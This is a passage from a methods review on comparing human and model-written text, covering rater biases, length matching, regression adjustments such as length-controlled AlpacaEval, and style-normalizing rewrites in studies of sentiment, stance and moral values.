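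Spelling hardly mattered either. Random changes to 30% of the characters made sentences barely legible but lowered the average only from 3.11 to 2.98. These changes may have little effect because the system checks for named behaviours, while the graders in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment gave one overall mark. But the two experiments also differ in their models and questions, and Walsh and Ivan's system drew on 26,571 human-rated answers. Giving the same texts to the same model, once with an overall question and once with specific ones, would show whether the wording of the task explains the difference.

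### Self-preference and perplexity

Self-preference means that a model rates its own output too highly. It is different from a preference for machine text in general, and a comparison with human text can't separate the two. Researchers need at least two models that each rate both models' writing. If A's text is simply better, both raters should score it higher by the same amount, so the remaining difference measures self-preference:

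combined self-preference = (A's rating of A − A's rating of B) − (B's rating of A − B's rating of B)

The result is the sum of the two models' self-preferences, and data from two models alone aren't enough to divide it between them. The 2024 draft by Laurito and colleagues has the necessary figures for product descriptions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each rater chose the model's description over the human one.

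| Rater | GPT-4's description | GPT-3.5's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 74% |

The combined self-preference is (88 − 62) − (89 − 74), or 11 points. The same calculation for abstracts gives −1. These figures are rough because percentages near 100 have little room to rise. Still, self-preference seems to be a small part of the models' preference for GPT-4's text. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's descriptions more often than its own, and Mixtral, from a different company, chose GPT-4's descriptions 95% of the time.

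Other studies do find self-preference. Xu, Li and Jiang report in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models favour résumés they generated over those by people or other models, even when the content is of comparable quality. Popov also detected some self-preference when three models rated 90 model-written texts.

One explanation for self-preference is that a model's own text has low perplexity for that model, and a rater might rate text highly because it is predictable rather than good. Wataoka and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after finding that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the rater had written it. If they are right, self-preference is a by-product of a wider preference for familiar text. That would also explain why raters rate the output of other models highly, since those models learned from similar data.

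Some later results fit this account. Slang and non-native phrasing are probably less predictable to a model than standard academic English, and Jadhav and colleagues' raters gave both lower scores. But a preference for formal writing would lower the scores in the same way. Formality and perplexity are also hard to separate in document retrieval.

Walsh and Ivan weren't testing whether raters simply reward predictable text, but their results fit that explanation poorly. Randomly changing 30% of the characters must raise perplexity enormously, yet scores barely moved. Adding a second copy of an answer lowers the average perplexity, because the copy is easy to predict from the first, yet it reduced the score. The low marks for AI essays in physics are also hard to explain this way. Perplexity may influence overall judgements of writing more than it influences a search for specific behaviours,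 but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Inferred and stated source

A rater can infer the source of a text from its wording or read it in the prompt, for instance in a label or filename. Blind rating removes only the stated source. In most of the experiments above, the rater saw only the text, so the results reflect style and whatever the rater inferred from it. To isolate the effect of a stated source, researchers keep the text the same and change the label.

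*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compares how people and language models judge human and machine text. It uses 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and a GPT-4 version of each passage. Thirteen models and 556 people chose the version that better matched the named style.

| Labels on the two versions | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-4's version |
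|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Without labels, the models showed no preference for either source. Swapping the correct labels moved their choices by 34.3 points towards GPT-4's version, compared with 13.7 points for people. In this task, the models' choices depended heavily on the stated source and apparently very little on the source they inferred. The label "AI-generated" counted against a text, which is the opposite of the direction Laurito and colleagues found. A study that told its rater which texts came from a model could therefore find a smaller advantage for model text than a blind study of the same texts, or even an advantage for human text.

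However, the direction of the effect varies by model. Popov had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents he had written, changing only the filename in the prompt. Some names suggested a human author, such as "Document_from_Sergey", and others named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Compared with a neutral or human name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT and by 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude.

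The effects on some individual documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored one document 0.75 points higher, and another 0.56 points lower, when the filename named Claude instead of a rival model. With only four documents, it is hard to know which features cause the change. Because the effect of a label varies between documents, researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every score.

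Removing explicit statements of a text's source is easier than removing stylistic cues. Before rating, researchers can delete filenames, usernames, bylines and phrases such as "as an AI language model", but the rater can still infer things from the style that remains.

### From quality ratings to sentiment, morality and stance

Style has more room to influence a rater's judgment of whether an essay is good than of whether it clearly supports a carbon tax, because quality has no agreed definition. The grading experiments are consistent with this. Style had little effect on marks in mathematics and programming. In the physics study, the models ranked answers to structured questions much as people did, with correlations above 0.6, but their rankings of essays did not closely match people's.

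By that reasoning, an explicit stance should be among the easier things to label fairly, while a two-sided answer that only hints at a preference is probably harder. Ratings from 1 to 10 of how strongly a text appeals to fairness may behave more like essay marks, because people would also disagree about what separates a 6 from a 7. Sentiment falls in between, because most readers can recognize an angry complaint, but a rater could easily mistake polite, fluent wording for a positive attitude.

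Quality ratings and tone may also affect each other. Li and colleagues counted words associated with topics such as risk, bias and attacks in the papers' abstracts. Human papers with more of these words got lower review scores, while model papers with more of them got higher scores. The model papers kept a positive tone even on these subjects, and Li and colleagues suspect that the reviewers penalize negative framing. This is a correlation, and the human papers on these topics may have differed in other ways. If they are right, asking a model which text makes the better moral argument would partly measure which text is more upbeat.

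In the experiment closest to stance labelling, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on topics such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, one without a source and nine with a stated author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Average agreement was mostly above 90% when no source was given. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations.

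In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The statement favours independence whoever wrote it, so a rater asked only to label its position might well have given the same answer both times. The experiment shows that a stated source can change how a model responds to political content, but not that it changes which position the model would label the content as supporting. Because models wrote all 4,800 statements, the experiment also can't show whether raters treat human and model text differently.

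None of these experiments uses human labels of sentiment, moral foundations or stance to compare a rater's errors on human text with its errors on model text. The earlier check of GPT-4o's labels covered only model-written advice. Even a rater that agrees with people equally well on both sources could create a false gap between them by scoring one too high and the other too low.

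## Matching texts on length

Length is the easiest difference between human and model text to remove, because a program can count words exactly. Researchers can control length when they generate the model text, when they select or cut the texts, or when they analyse the scores. These methods measure different things, and the choice of method can change whether human or model text scores higher.

### Asking the model for a set length

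If the human comments in a study average 60 words, the researcher can ask the model for 60-word answers. The comparison then shows what the model writes when asked for answers about as long as the human comments.

Models often miss the requested length. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* gives totals for four models that received the same requests for 500 words of academic prose. GPT-5 Mini's texts averaged 580 tokens, about a quarter more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 468. Even if the average length matches, the spread may still differ. If half the human comments have 20 words and half have 100, a set of 60-word answers has the same average but matches none of the comments in length. Requesting a separate model text at the length of each human text avoids this.

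The instruction can also change what the model says. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 for concise answers that covered only the most crucial points and for detailed ones that covered every relevant aspect. By their measure, the detailed answers contained more information. A model that discusses cost, safety and fairness in 250 words may mention only cost and safety in 60. The short answer shows which considerations the model keeps under a tight limit, but a user who sets no limit would also read about fairness.

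The target length is partly arbitrary because many questions have no obvious expected length, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues. Asking for texts of two or three different lengths would show how much the result depends on the target.

### Continuing or rewriting a human text

Continuation designs, like the one Reinhart and colleagues used, show how a model continues a text someone else began. They work well for studying style but less well for studying values, because the opening usually sets the stance. If the first 500 words attack a carbon tax, a competent continuation will attack it too, whatever the model would have written without that opening.

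The comparison has to use the human second passage, because in the English texts that Milička and colleagues used, the second parts were already less involved and more informational than the first parts.

Excluding failed continuations can make the sample unrepresentative. Reinhart and colleagues started with 2,000 academic articles and excluded model texts under 100 words. If any model gave no usable response for an article, they dropped that article for all models, which left 1,227 articles. If models refuse more often when a text describes violence or abuse, the same rule in a study of values would remove many of the texts with the most moral language.

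Having a model rewrite human texts keeps the content even closer. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, in its own words without adding or omitting anything substantive. The prompt didn't specify a length. The model refused four articles because it identified their content as sensitive, which left 496 pairs. The originals averaged 511 words and the rewrites 496 words, so giving the model the same content nearly equalized length.

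Even this small difference affected the results. Cekini and colleagues estimated how long each text would take to read:

| | Human articles | Model rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds |

The rewrites had fewer words, so their predicted total reading time was slightly lower even though their predicted time per word was higher. A study that reported only one of these results would give the wrong impression. The researchers trained and tested the prediction model on human writing, so part of the 3.5-millisecond difference per word could come from how the model handles machine text.

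Rewriting shows how a model words content that a person chose, but not whether the model would have raised fairness more often, because the prompt tells it to cover the same points. Cekini and colleagues also used the rewrites as the model returned them, so the content matches only as far as the model followed that instruction.

### Selecting texts of similar length

When the texts already exist, a researcher can keep only those of similar length, or pair each human text with a model text about as long. The results then apply to texts of the selected lengths, which may be unusual for one source or both.

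Suppose most human comments on a forum have 30 to 100 words and most model answers have 200 to 350. The few texts that can be matched, at around 150 words, are unusually long human comments and unusually short model answers. The people who wrote 150 words may have been unusually angry or well informed, and the short model answers may be partial refusals or replies to simple questions. A difference between these groups is weak evidence of how typical human and model texts differ.

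One way to keep every human text is to generate several model answers to each question and choose the one closest in length to the human answer. Hu and colleagues used a similar method to compare chatbots. They kept every answer from the model under test and compared it with a reference answer from the same length interval. However, the model answers chosen to match short human comments may be unusual for the model.

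Matching can show that an apparent effect depends on length. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) tests whether giving a model a structured account of a patient's thinking changes the case descriptions it writes. For one item, the patient's sense of current threat, the effect fell from 0.27 standard deviations to 0.03 once the paired descriptions had similar lengths. The effects on two other items, appraisals and coping strategies, stayed large. Both also kept more than 90% of their size in a regression that controlled for length, so a weakness in either method is unlikely to explain them.

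### Cutting texts and scoring passages

Researchers can keep every text in the sample by cutting each one to the length of the shortest. If they keep the beginning of each text, they are comparing how texts from each source open.

Cutting the ends of texts to match their lengths can remove the conclusion that states the stance, such as a model's recommendation of a carbon tax after it lists arguments for and against one. Keeping the end of each text instead would preserve the recommendation but lose the reasons for it.

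Openings also differ from the rest of a text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* used a classifier to compare student reports from before ChatGPT with expert articles and model text. On average, the classifier gave the middle fifth of a student report a 97% probability of being student writing, but the first fifth 33%. Cutting a model's text to the length of a human comment therefore means comparing a complete comment with what may be only an introduction.

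A researcher can check how much a tool's results depend on text length by cutting the same texts to several lengths and comparing the results. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, did this with 20,000 Reddit comments. They measured how similar the comments were by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each text. With the model DeBERTa, average similarity rose from 0.904 for the first ten words to 0.968 for the first 150. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Cutting texts to the same length matters much less with a tool like mpnet, but a researcher has to run the test to know whether their own tool behaves that way.

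Liu and Shu also describe a simulation that would be easy to adapt to studies of values. A researcher makes two copies of a pool of long human texts, then cuts one to the lengths in the human corpus and the other to the lengths in the model corpus. Both copies contain only human writing, so any gap between them comes from length and from what the cutting removed. When Liu and Shu applied the idea to an earlier claim that conservative comments had become more alike than liberal ones after 2022, differences in length alone reproduced 78% of the reported effect.

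Dividing each text into passages of, say, 100 words and averaging their scores uses the whole text and shows how moral or positive a typical passage is. Averaging within each text first keeps a text with five passages from counting five times as much as a text with one. This method still doesn't solve the problem of position, because a short comment's only passage contains its opening and conclusion, while most passages from a long answer come from the middle.

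### Adjusting by regression

Regression leaves the texts alone and adjusts the scores. The simplest version fits

score = baseline + *c* × source + *b* × length

where source is again 1 for model text and 0 for human text. The coefficient *b* is the average change in score for each extra word, and *c* is the estimated gap between human and model texts of equal length.

The reliability of the estimate depends on how much the human and model texts overlap in length. If the human texts have 40 to 120 words and the model texts 200 to 400, they don't overlap at all. The regression then has to extend the human line to longer texts or the model line to shorter ones, and the data can't show whether the line stays straight. VADER's compound score, for instance, levels off as texts get longer, so a straight line fitted to short texts would overstate the effect of length on long ones.

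The equation also assumes that an extra word has the same effect in human and model text. A study by Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, suggests that this assumption can fail. They compressed texts with gzip, which shrinks files by exploiting repeated strings, so more regular text shrinks by a larger proportion. They used the continuations that Reinhart and colleagues had collected, and they limited their main comparison to texts of 466 to 489 words. At that length, model text was more compressible on average than human text.

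They then compressed the first sentence of each text, the first two, the first three and so on. After about 20 sentences, model text became more compressible as it grew longer, while human text stayed about the same. A single slope for both sources would therefore be too steep for human text and too shallow for model text. Adding an interaction gives each source its own slope:

score = baseline + *c* × source + *b* × length + *d* × source × length

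The gap is now *c* + *d* × length, so the researcher has to report it at particular lengths.

The pattern also depends on the kind of text. Hadad and colleagues compared posts on Reddit with posts on Moltbook, a platform where AI agents write to one another. The model posts were slightly less compressible than the human posts at shorter lengths, and the gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. Moral dictionary scores might vary with length quite differently, since compressibility isn't a measure of values. But the study is a good reason to plot scores against length separately for each source, in the genre under study, before choosing a correction.

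### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known regression adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, a chatbot test that gives a model 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo serves as both the baseline model and the rater, which compares each of the model's answers with the baseline's. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the rater prefers its answer. Because the rater favoured long answers, a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

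Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum into a probability:

probability of winning = logistic(model + *φ* × tanh(*D*) + instruction)

The model term represents the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows some instructions to suit the model better than others. *D* is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length affects the rater's choices for that model. Dubois and colleagues calculated the length-controlled win rate by setting *D* to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities.

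Suppose the model and instruction terms sum to zero for one instruction, *φ* is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The predicted chance of winning is 65%, and setting the length difference to zero lowers it to 50%.

When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment raised the win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. It also increased the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and a ranking from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models that increase was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

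Dubois and colleagues also showed how to inflate the regression's estimate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this estimate to 12.2%. A similar error could occur by accident in a comparison of values. If a model's short answers are mostly refusals, a regression may treat their lack of moral language as an effect of length.

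Later work found that the adjustment doesn't entirely remove the influence of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that one model's adjusted win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the benchmark never checks whether a model produced any answers as short as the baseline's. One model in that study had a surprisingly high adjusted score after training made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average, which the paper tentatively attributes to extrapolation.

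LMSYS (2024), the group behind the human votes, extended the method to formatting by adding counts of headings, bold text and lists to its ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also controls for sentiment and emoji. These added controls lowered the rank of models that write enthusiastically, such as Grok 3. Controlling for sentiment may be sensible when ranking chatbots, but in a study of sentiment it would remove what the study is trying to measure.

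The length-controlled score is still used, for example in *SP^2DPO* (2026), but its coefficients are specific to one rater and one set of instructions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four newer raters on six datasets. Their accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, but this pattern was not consistent across all six. A length correction estimated on one dataset may therefore not suit another.

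### When length is part of the difference

Matching and adjustment both treat length as a nuisance variable, but sometimes a text is longer because it says more about the construct. Suppose people answer a question about care for an elderly parent in 100 words and mention duty to family. A model also mentions duty to family, but adds a paragraph on the parent's dignity and another on fairness between siblings, bringing its answer to 200 words. The model's answer contains more moral considerations, and adjusting for length would remove much of that difference because the added considerations made the answer longer.

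Adjusting for length would make more sense if the extra 100 words had been practical instructions instead. Length would then be unrelated to the answer's values, and any effect it had on the score would be an artefact. But the two cases can have identical word counts and moral scores, so the regression would adjust both by the same amount.

Adjusting for something that the source affects can also introduce a new bias, which statisticians call post-treatment bias. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) explains the general problem. In a comparison of human and model text, length depends on the source but also on other things, such as how much a person cares about the topic. Among 200-word texts, the human ones come mainly from people who care a great deal, while the model ones are ordinary answers, so matching on length has made the two groups less comparable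 in another respect.

Controlling for more of the text leaves less variation in the concept being studied. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) notes that if a researcher measures a concept from a text and then controls for the whole text, no variation in the concept remains.

Studies of language-model raters show that a correlation between scores and length need not be a bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), raters gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the analysis included human scores of the same answers, apparently because people also scored the longer answers higher. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones but preferred an ordinary answer to the same answer pasted three times, so it was responding to the added information more than to length.

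People may also have a length bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, the measured preference for longer responses was 12.9 points for human judges and 17.3 for language models. Removing all 17.3 points would remove a preference that people mostly share, since the models exceeded human judges by only 4.4 points. Similarly, for moral or sentiment scores, if human labels are available at different lengths, the researcher can limit the correction to the part of the length effect that is absent from people's own judgements.

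### One data set scored four ways

Three human texts and three model texts, all invented, show how much the choice of method can matter.

| Text | Words | Moral words | Moral words in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Human B | 150 | 3 | 2 |
| Human C | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Model A | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 300 | 5 | 2 |
| Model C | 400 | 7 | 2 |

Within each source, texts have one more moral word for every extra 50 words, so the regression slope is 0.02 moral words per word. The model texts average 300 words and the human texts 150. At that slope, the model texts should have three more moral words than the human texts, but they have only two more, so the adjusted gap is −1.

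| Scoring method | Human average | Model average | Gap (model minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Moral words per 100 words | 2.00 | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| Count in the first 100 words | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Count adjusted by regression to 225 words | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1 |

Depending on the calculation, the model uses more moral words than people, fewer, or the same number, even though every calculation is done correctly. The regression result is less certain than it looks because the two sources overlap in length only at 200 words, where Human C has four moral words and Model A has three. At all other lengths, the adjustment assumes that the relationship between length and moral words is linear for both sources.

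Deciding which result is right requires reading what the model wrote after its first 100 words. If it raised new moral considerations there, the raw gap of two words is close to the difference a study of values is meant to measure, and the regression has subtracted it. If it mostly repeated the user's own words about what was fair, the raw gap exaggerates how much the model moralizes.

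## Rewriting both corpora in a common style

Texts of equal length can still differ in layout, wording and tone. Style normalization can reduce these differences, but the rewriting model may change one source more than the other and may remove some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

### The procedure

The researcher first strips formatting such as bold markers, bullet points and emoji from every text, using the same rules for both sources. The researcher must decide separately whether to keep headings, because they can contain moral words. Reading a sample of the stripped texts helps catch errors. For example, removing bold markers caused Kirichenko's software to treat headings as prose.

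The researcher next chooses a target style, which can be that of the human corpus, that of the model corpus or a third style, such as plain news prose. A third style requires changes to both corpora. If the researcher only rewrites the model text in the human style, all the rewriter's mistakes end up in the model corpus.

One model then rewrites every text with the same prompt and settings, without any information about who wrote it. For a study of stance, the prompt might specify plain English that keeps every claim, reason and recommendation, and how firmly the writer holds them.

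People then compare the rewrites with the originals. If a rewrite fails or the rewriter refuses, the researcher should drop both sources' answers to that question. Otherwise one corpus could lose more of its most heated texts than the other.

Finally, the scoring tool scores the rewritten texts. The original scores are worth reporting too, because the two sets are related by simple arithmetic:

gap after rewriting = gap before rewriting + (average change in model texts − average change in human texts)

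If rewriting changes both sources' scores by the same amount, the gap stays as it was.

### Stripping, paraphrase, translation and neutral tone

Plain stripping is the most predictable method, since a fixed rule can't add an argument or soften a complaint. It also changes style the least, because it leaves participial clauses, abstract nouns and polite wording in place.

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording and sentence structure, but the result is in the rewriter's own style. Even models asked for minimal edits cut many pronouns from people's essays. This is acceptable for normalization as long as both corpora end up in the same style. A paraphrase can also raise a text's score, as polishing did in the LLM-REVal experiment.

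In round-trip translation, software translates a text into another language and back. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, tested whether detection tools still worked on texts translated from English to Chinese and back. They report F1, which is 1 only if a tool finds every model text and flags no human ones. On news articles, the F1 of a tool based on how predictable each word is fell from 0.83 to 0.72, while that of a tool based on sentiment fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. Translation removed some traces of the source but left many others.

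Neutral-tone rewriting is meant to produce objective, unemotional prose. Of the four methods, it makes the largest deliberate change to tone, so it is the riskiest for studies of sentiment.

| Method | What it mainly changes | Main risk in a study of values |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping | Layout, emoji, links | Most style differences remain |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | The rewriter adds or drops reasons |
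| Round-trip translation | Wording and idiom | Strong or slangy wording comes back milder |
| Neutral-tone rewriting | Emotional and evaluative wording | The construct disappears with the style |

### Why one source may change more than the other

A text that is already close to the target style needs few changes. If the rewriter produces formal prose, it may leave a chatbot's answer almost intact but turn an angry forum comment into a different kind of text.

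Rewriting can change some collections of text more than others even when people wrote all of them. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had three models rewrite several collections of human writing and measured how similar each rewrite was to its original. Rewrites of speeches in the US Congress were the most similar to their originals, and rewrites of Facebook posts were the least similar. The collections differ in more than formality, but forum comments and chatbot answers differ in many of the same ways.

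Two studies of machine-text detection bear on the problem more directly, because their methods rely on rewriting to change human and model text by different amounts. They are *DSIPA* and *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), whose method is called SentiDetect. In both, GPT-4 rewrites a text several times under instructions such as to polish it in a machine-like, objective tone. A language model then gives the original and each rewrite probabilities for negative, neutral and positive sentiment. The sentiment shift is the absolute difference between these log probabilities before and after rewriting, averaged over the rewrites. The method labels a text as model-written if its shift is below a threshold.

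Both studies used Reuters news articles, programming problems, student essays, abstracts of scientific papers and Yelp reviews, along with model-written versions of each. Both report that neutral rewriting shifts the sentiment of human text more than that of model text. Neither tabulates the average shift for each source, so the best guide to its size is how well it separates them. These are SentiDetect's F1 scores, out of 100:

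| Kind of text | Human versus GPT-4 | Human versus Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 59.0 | 70.2 |
| Programming problems | 78.3 | 95.7 |
| Student essays | 58.8 | 72.4 |
| Paper abstracts | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 77.0 | 85.6 |

If half the texts come from a model, labelling every text as model-written gives an F1 of 66.7. Compared with that baseline, the shift helps very little in identifying GPT-4's news articles and essays, but helps considerably with its reviews and abstracts. *DSIPA* reports an F1 of about 89 for news with nearly the same method, and it is not clear why the figures differ so much. The two papers share most of their authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

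Model text may shift less partly because GPT-4 leaves its own writing alone. This can't fully explain the difference, because the method separated Llama's text from human text better than it separated GPT-4's for all five kinds of text. Human writing may also contain more emotional variation for the rewriter to flatten. *DSIPA* reports a separate measurement of the original texts, in which sentiment changed by about 0.31 from one sentence to the next in human text and by about 0.15 in model text.

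Rewriting both corpora in a common style can create a difference that wasn't in the originals. Suppose human and model complaints both average −0.40 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Rewriting them in a neutral style raises the human average to −0.10 but the model average only to −0.30, which makes the model's complaints look more negative than people's.

The detection results can't show how large such a gap would be. The measured shift is an absolute value, so it doesn't indicate whether a text became more positive or more negative, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel in an average. Logarithms also exaggerate changes in small probabilities, so a fall in the probability of negative sentiment from 5% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 50% to 10%. A large shift on this measure may therefore hardly affect an average sentiment score.

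Unequal change isn't always a fault, either. Suppose readers find human and model complaints equally negative, but the scoring tool gives the human complaints −0.40 and the model's −0.20 because it counts polite wording as positive. A good rewrite would lower the model's score to −0.40 and leave the human score unchanged, since only the model's score was wrong. To tell this case from the previous one, the researcher needs readers' judgements of the original texts.

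### Which signs of personal traits survived

*Secret Keepers* tested whether a text still reveals things about its author after a model has rewritten it. The researchers had texts from people whose gender, age, political party, personality, empathy or moral values they knew from other sources. For moral values, they used 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had completed a moral foundations questionnaire. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrote the texts under two prompts, one to improve syntax and grammar and the other simply to rephrase.

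Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from the original texts, then tested them on both the originals and the rewrites. Average F1 was 6% lower on the rewrites. Most combinations of classifier, rewriter and prompt showed no significant decline, but 31% of those for gender and 25% of those for empathy declined significantly. Predictions of the care moral foundation were more accurate after rewriting. The researchers suspect that the models' training on human feedback is responsible.

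The errors that rewriting introduced are more worrying for a study of values than the drop in accuracy. When rewriting turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the error tended to make the author look more concerned with the moral foundations, less empathetic, older or more Democratic. If rewriting raises the moral scores of human text but not those of model text, normalization could hide a real gap. But the study rewrote only human texts, so it doesn't show how much the scores of model text would have changed.

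The researchers also checked whether known links between traits and kinds of words remained after rewriting, measuring each kind as a share of all the words in a text. The link between concern for purity (also called sanctity) and religious words remained with every rewriter and prompt, but the link between fairness and religious words disappeared. Some rewrites showed a link between loyalty and prosocial words that was absent from the originals. Among non-moral traits, neurotic authors still used more negative emotion words, but the link between openness and long words disappeared.

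These results show only whether each correlation was statistically significant. A very small change in the text can move a correlation from just above the threshold to just below it, so "disappeared" may overstate what happened to some links. The study also measures how word use relates to the writers' questionnaire answers, not to the moral content of their posts, and someone who cares deeply about fairness can write a post about something else. Still, if rewriting weakens some links and creates others, a researcher can't assume that a dictionary validated on original text will work equally well on rewrites.

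### Making moral justifications look human

*The Moral Turing Test*, a 2024 preprint by Garcia and colleagues, has since appeared in peer-reviewed form as *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026). It includes an experiment in which only the model text changed style.

Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family answered yes or no to 60 scenarios and justified their answers. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five people. New participants then guessed whether each answer came from a person or an AI and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the justification.

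The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers of the older model, davinci-002, to be shorter, contain typos and imitate human examples. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the original answers and less than 60% of the time with the rewritten ones, which was still better than chance.

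In scenarios without moral stakes, readers agreed more with the human answers, whether or not the model answers had been humanized. In impersonal dilemmas, they had no clear preference in either case. In personal dilemmas, readers who saw the original model answers leaned towards them, while readers who saw the humanized versions were neutral. Garcia and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the quality of the language probably affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

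The evidence for that change is weaker than it looks. The significant test compared three sets of answers, including some from a newer model, davinci-003, that had not been rewritten. Davinci-003 was also the only model whose answers to personal dilemmas readers significantly preferred to people's. The preference for davinci-002, whose answers were rewritten, wasn't significant even before the rewriting, so there was no firmly established advantage to remove. The rewriting targeted the length of answers and their typos, but neither predicted agreement.

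The agreement score may also have understated the effect, because it averages agreement with the decision and agreement with the justification. Making a justification shorter or less tidy should barely influence whether a reader agrees with a decision of "no".

Readers also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them, and this was still true after humanizing. Style can therefore affect agreement indirectly, by changing who readers think wrote an answer. A study that uses human ratings as its benchmark has to consider this even when raters aren't told the source.

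### GPT-4's moral reasoning against undergraduates'

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, but participants didn't know that a computer had written any of them. They answered questions such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, and rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When they later learned that one passage in each pair came from a computer, they identified it more often than chance would predict. The dispute over the experiment is about whether readers preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning or its prose.

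To make the comparison fairer, the researchers collected answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course and used only the highest-rated ones. GPT-4's first answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers asked it to stay under 600 characters. Its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and the researchers did not match the two sets for vocabulary or tone.

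*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, published in the same journal in November 2025, argues that the style of the passages produced these ratings. The original experiment can neither confirm this nor rule it out, because every passage with GPT-4's content also had GPT-4's style.

One pair of passages shows how hard it is to separate style from content. A man holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student writes that he "hurt an innocent man" and robbed a hard-working person to feed an addiction, although the description of the act doesn't say the robbery was completed. GPT-4 writes that he violated the passerby's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader may prefer GPT-4's passage because that phrase sounds impressive, but the phrase also gives a reason the student doesn't, that the threat was wrong because it violated the passerby's rights.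 A rewriter told to remove formal language might change it to "he scared him", which would remove the appeal to rights along with the formality.

### When rewriting removes the construct

Researchers have good reason to treat emotive and moralized wording as a nuisance. A model may call every decision "crucial" and every disagreement an "ethical concern" out of stylistic habit, and its text then scores high on moral language whatever it recommends. If a person and a model give the same advice for the same reasons, it would be odd to say that they expressed different values because one of them used the word "dignity" more often.

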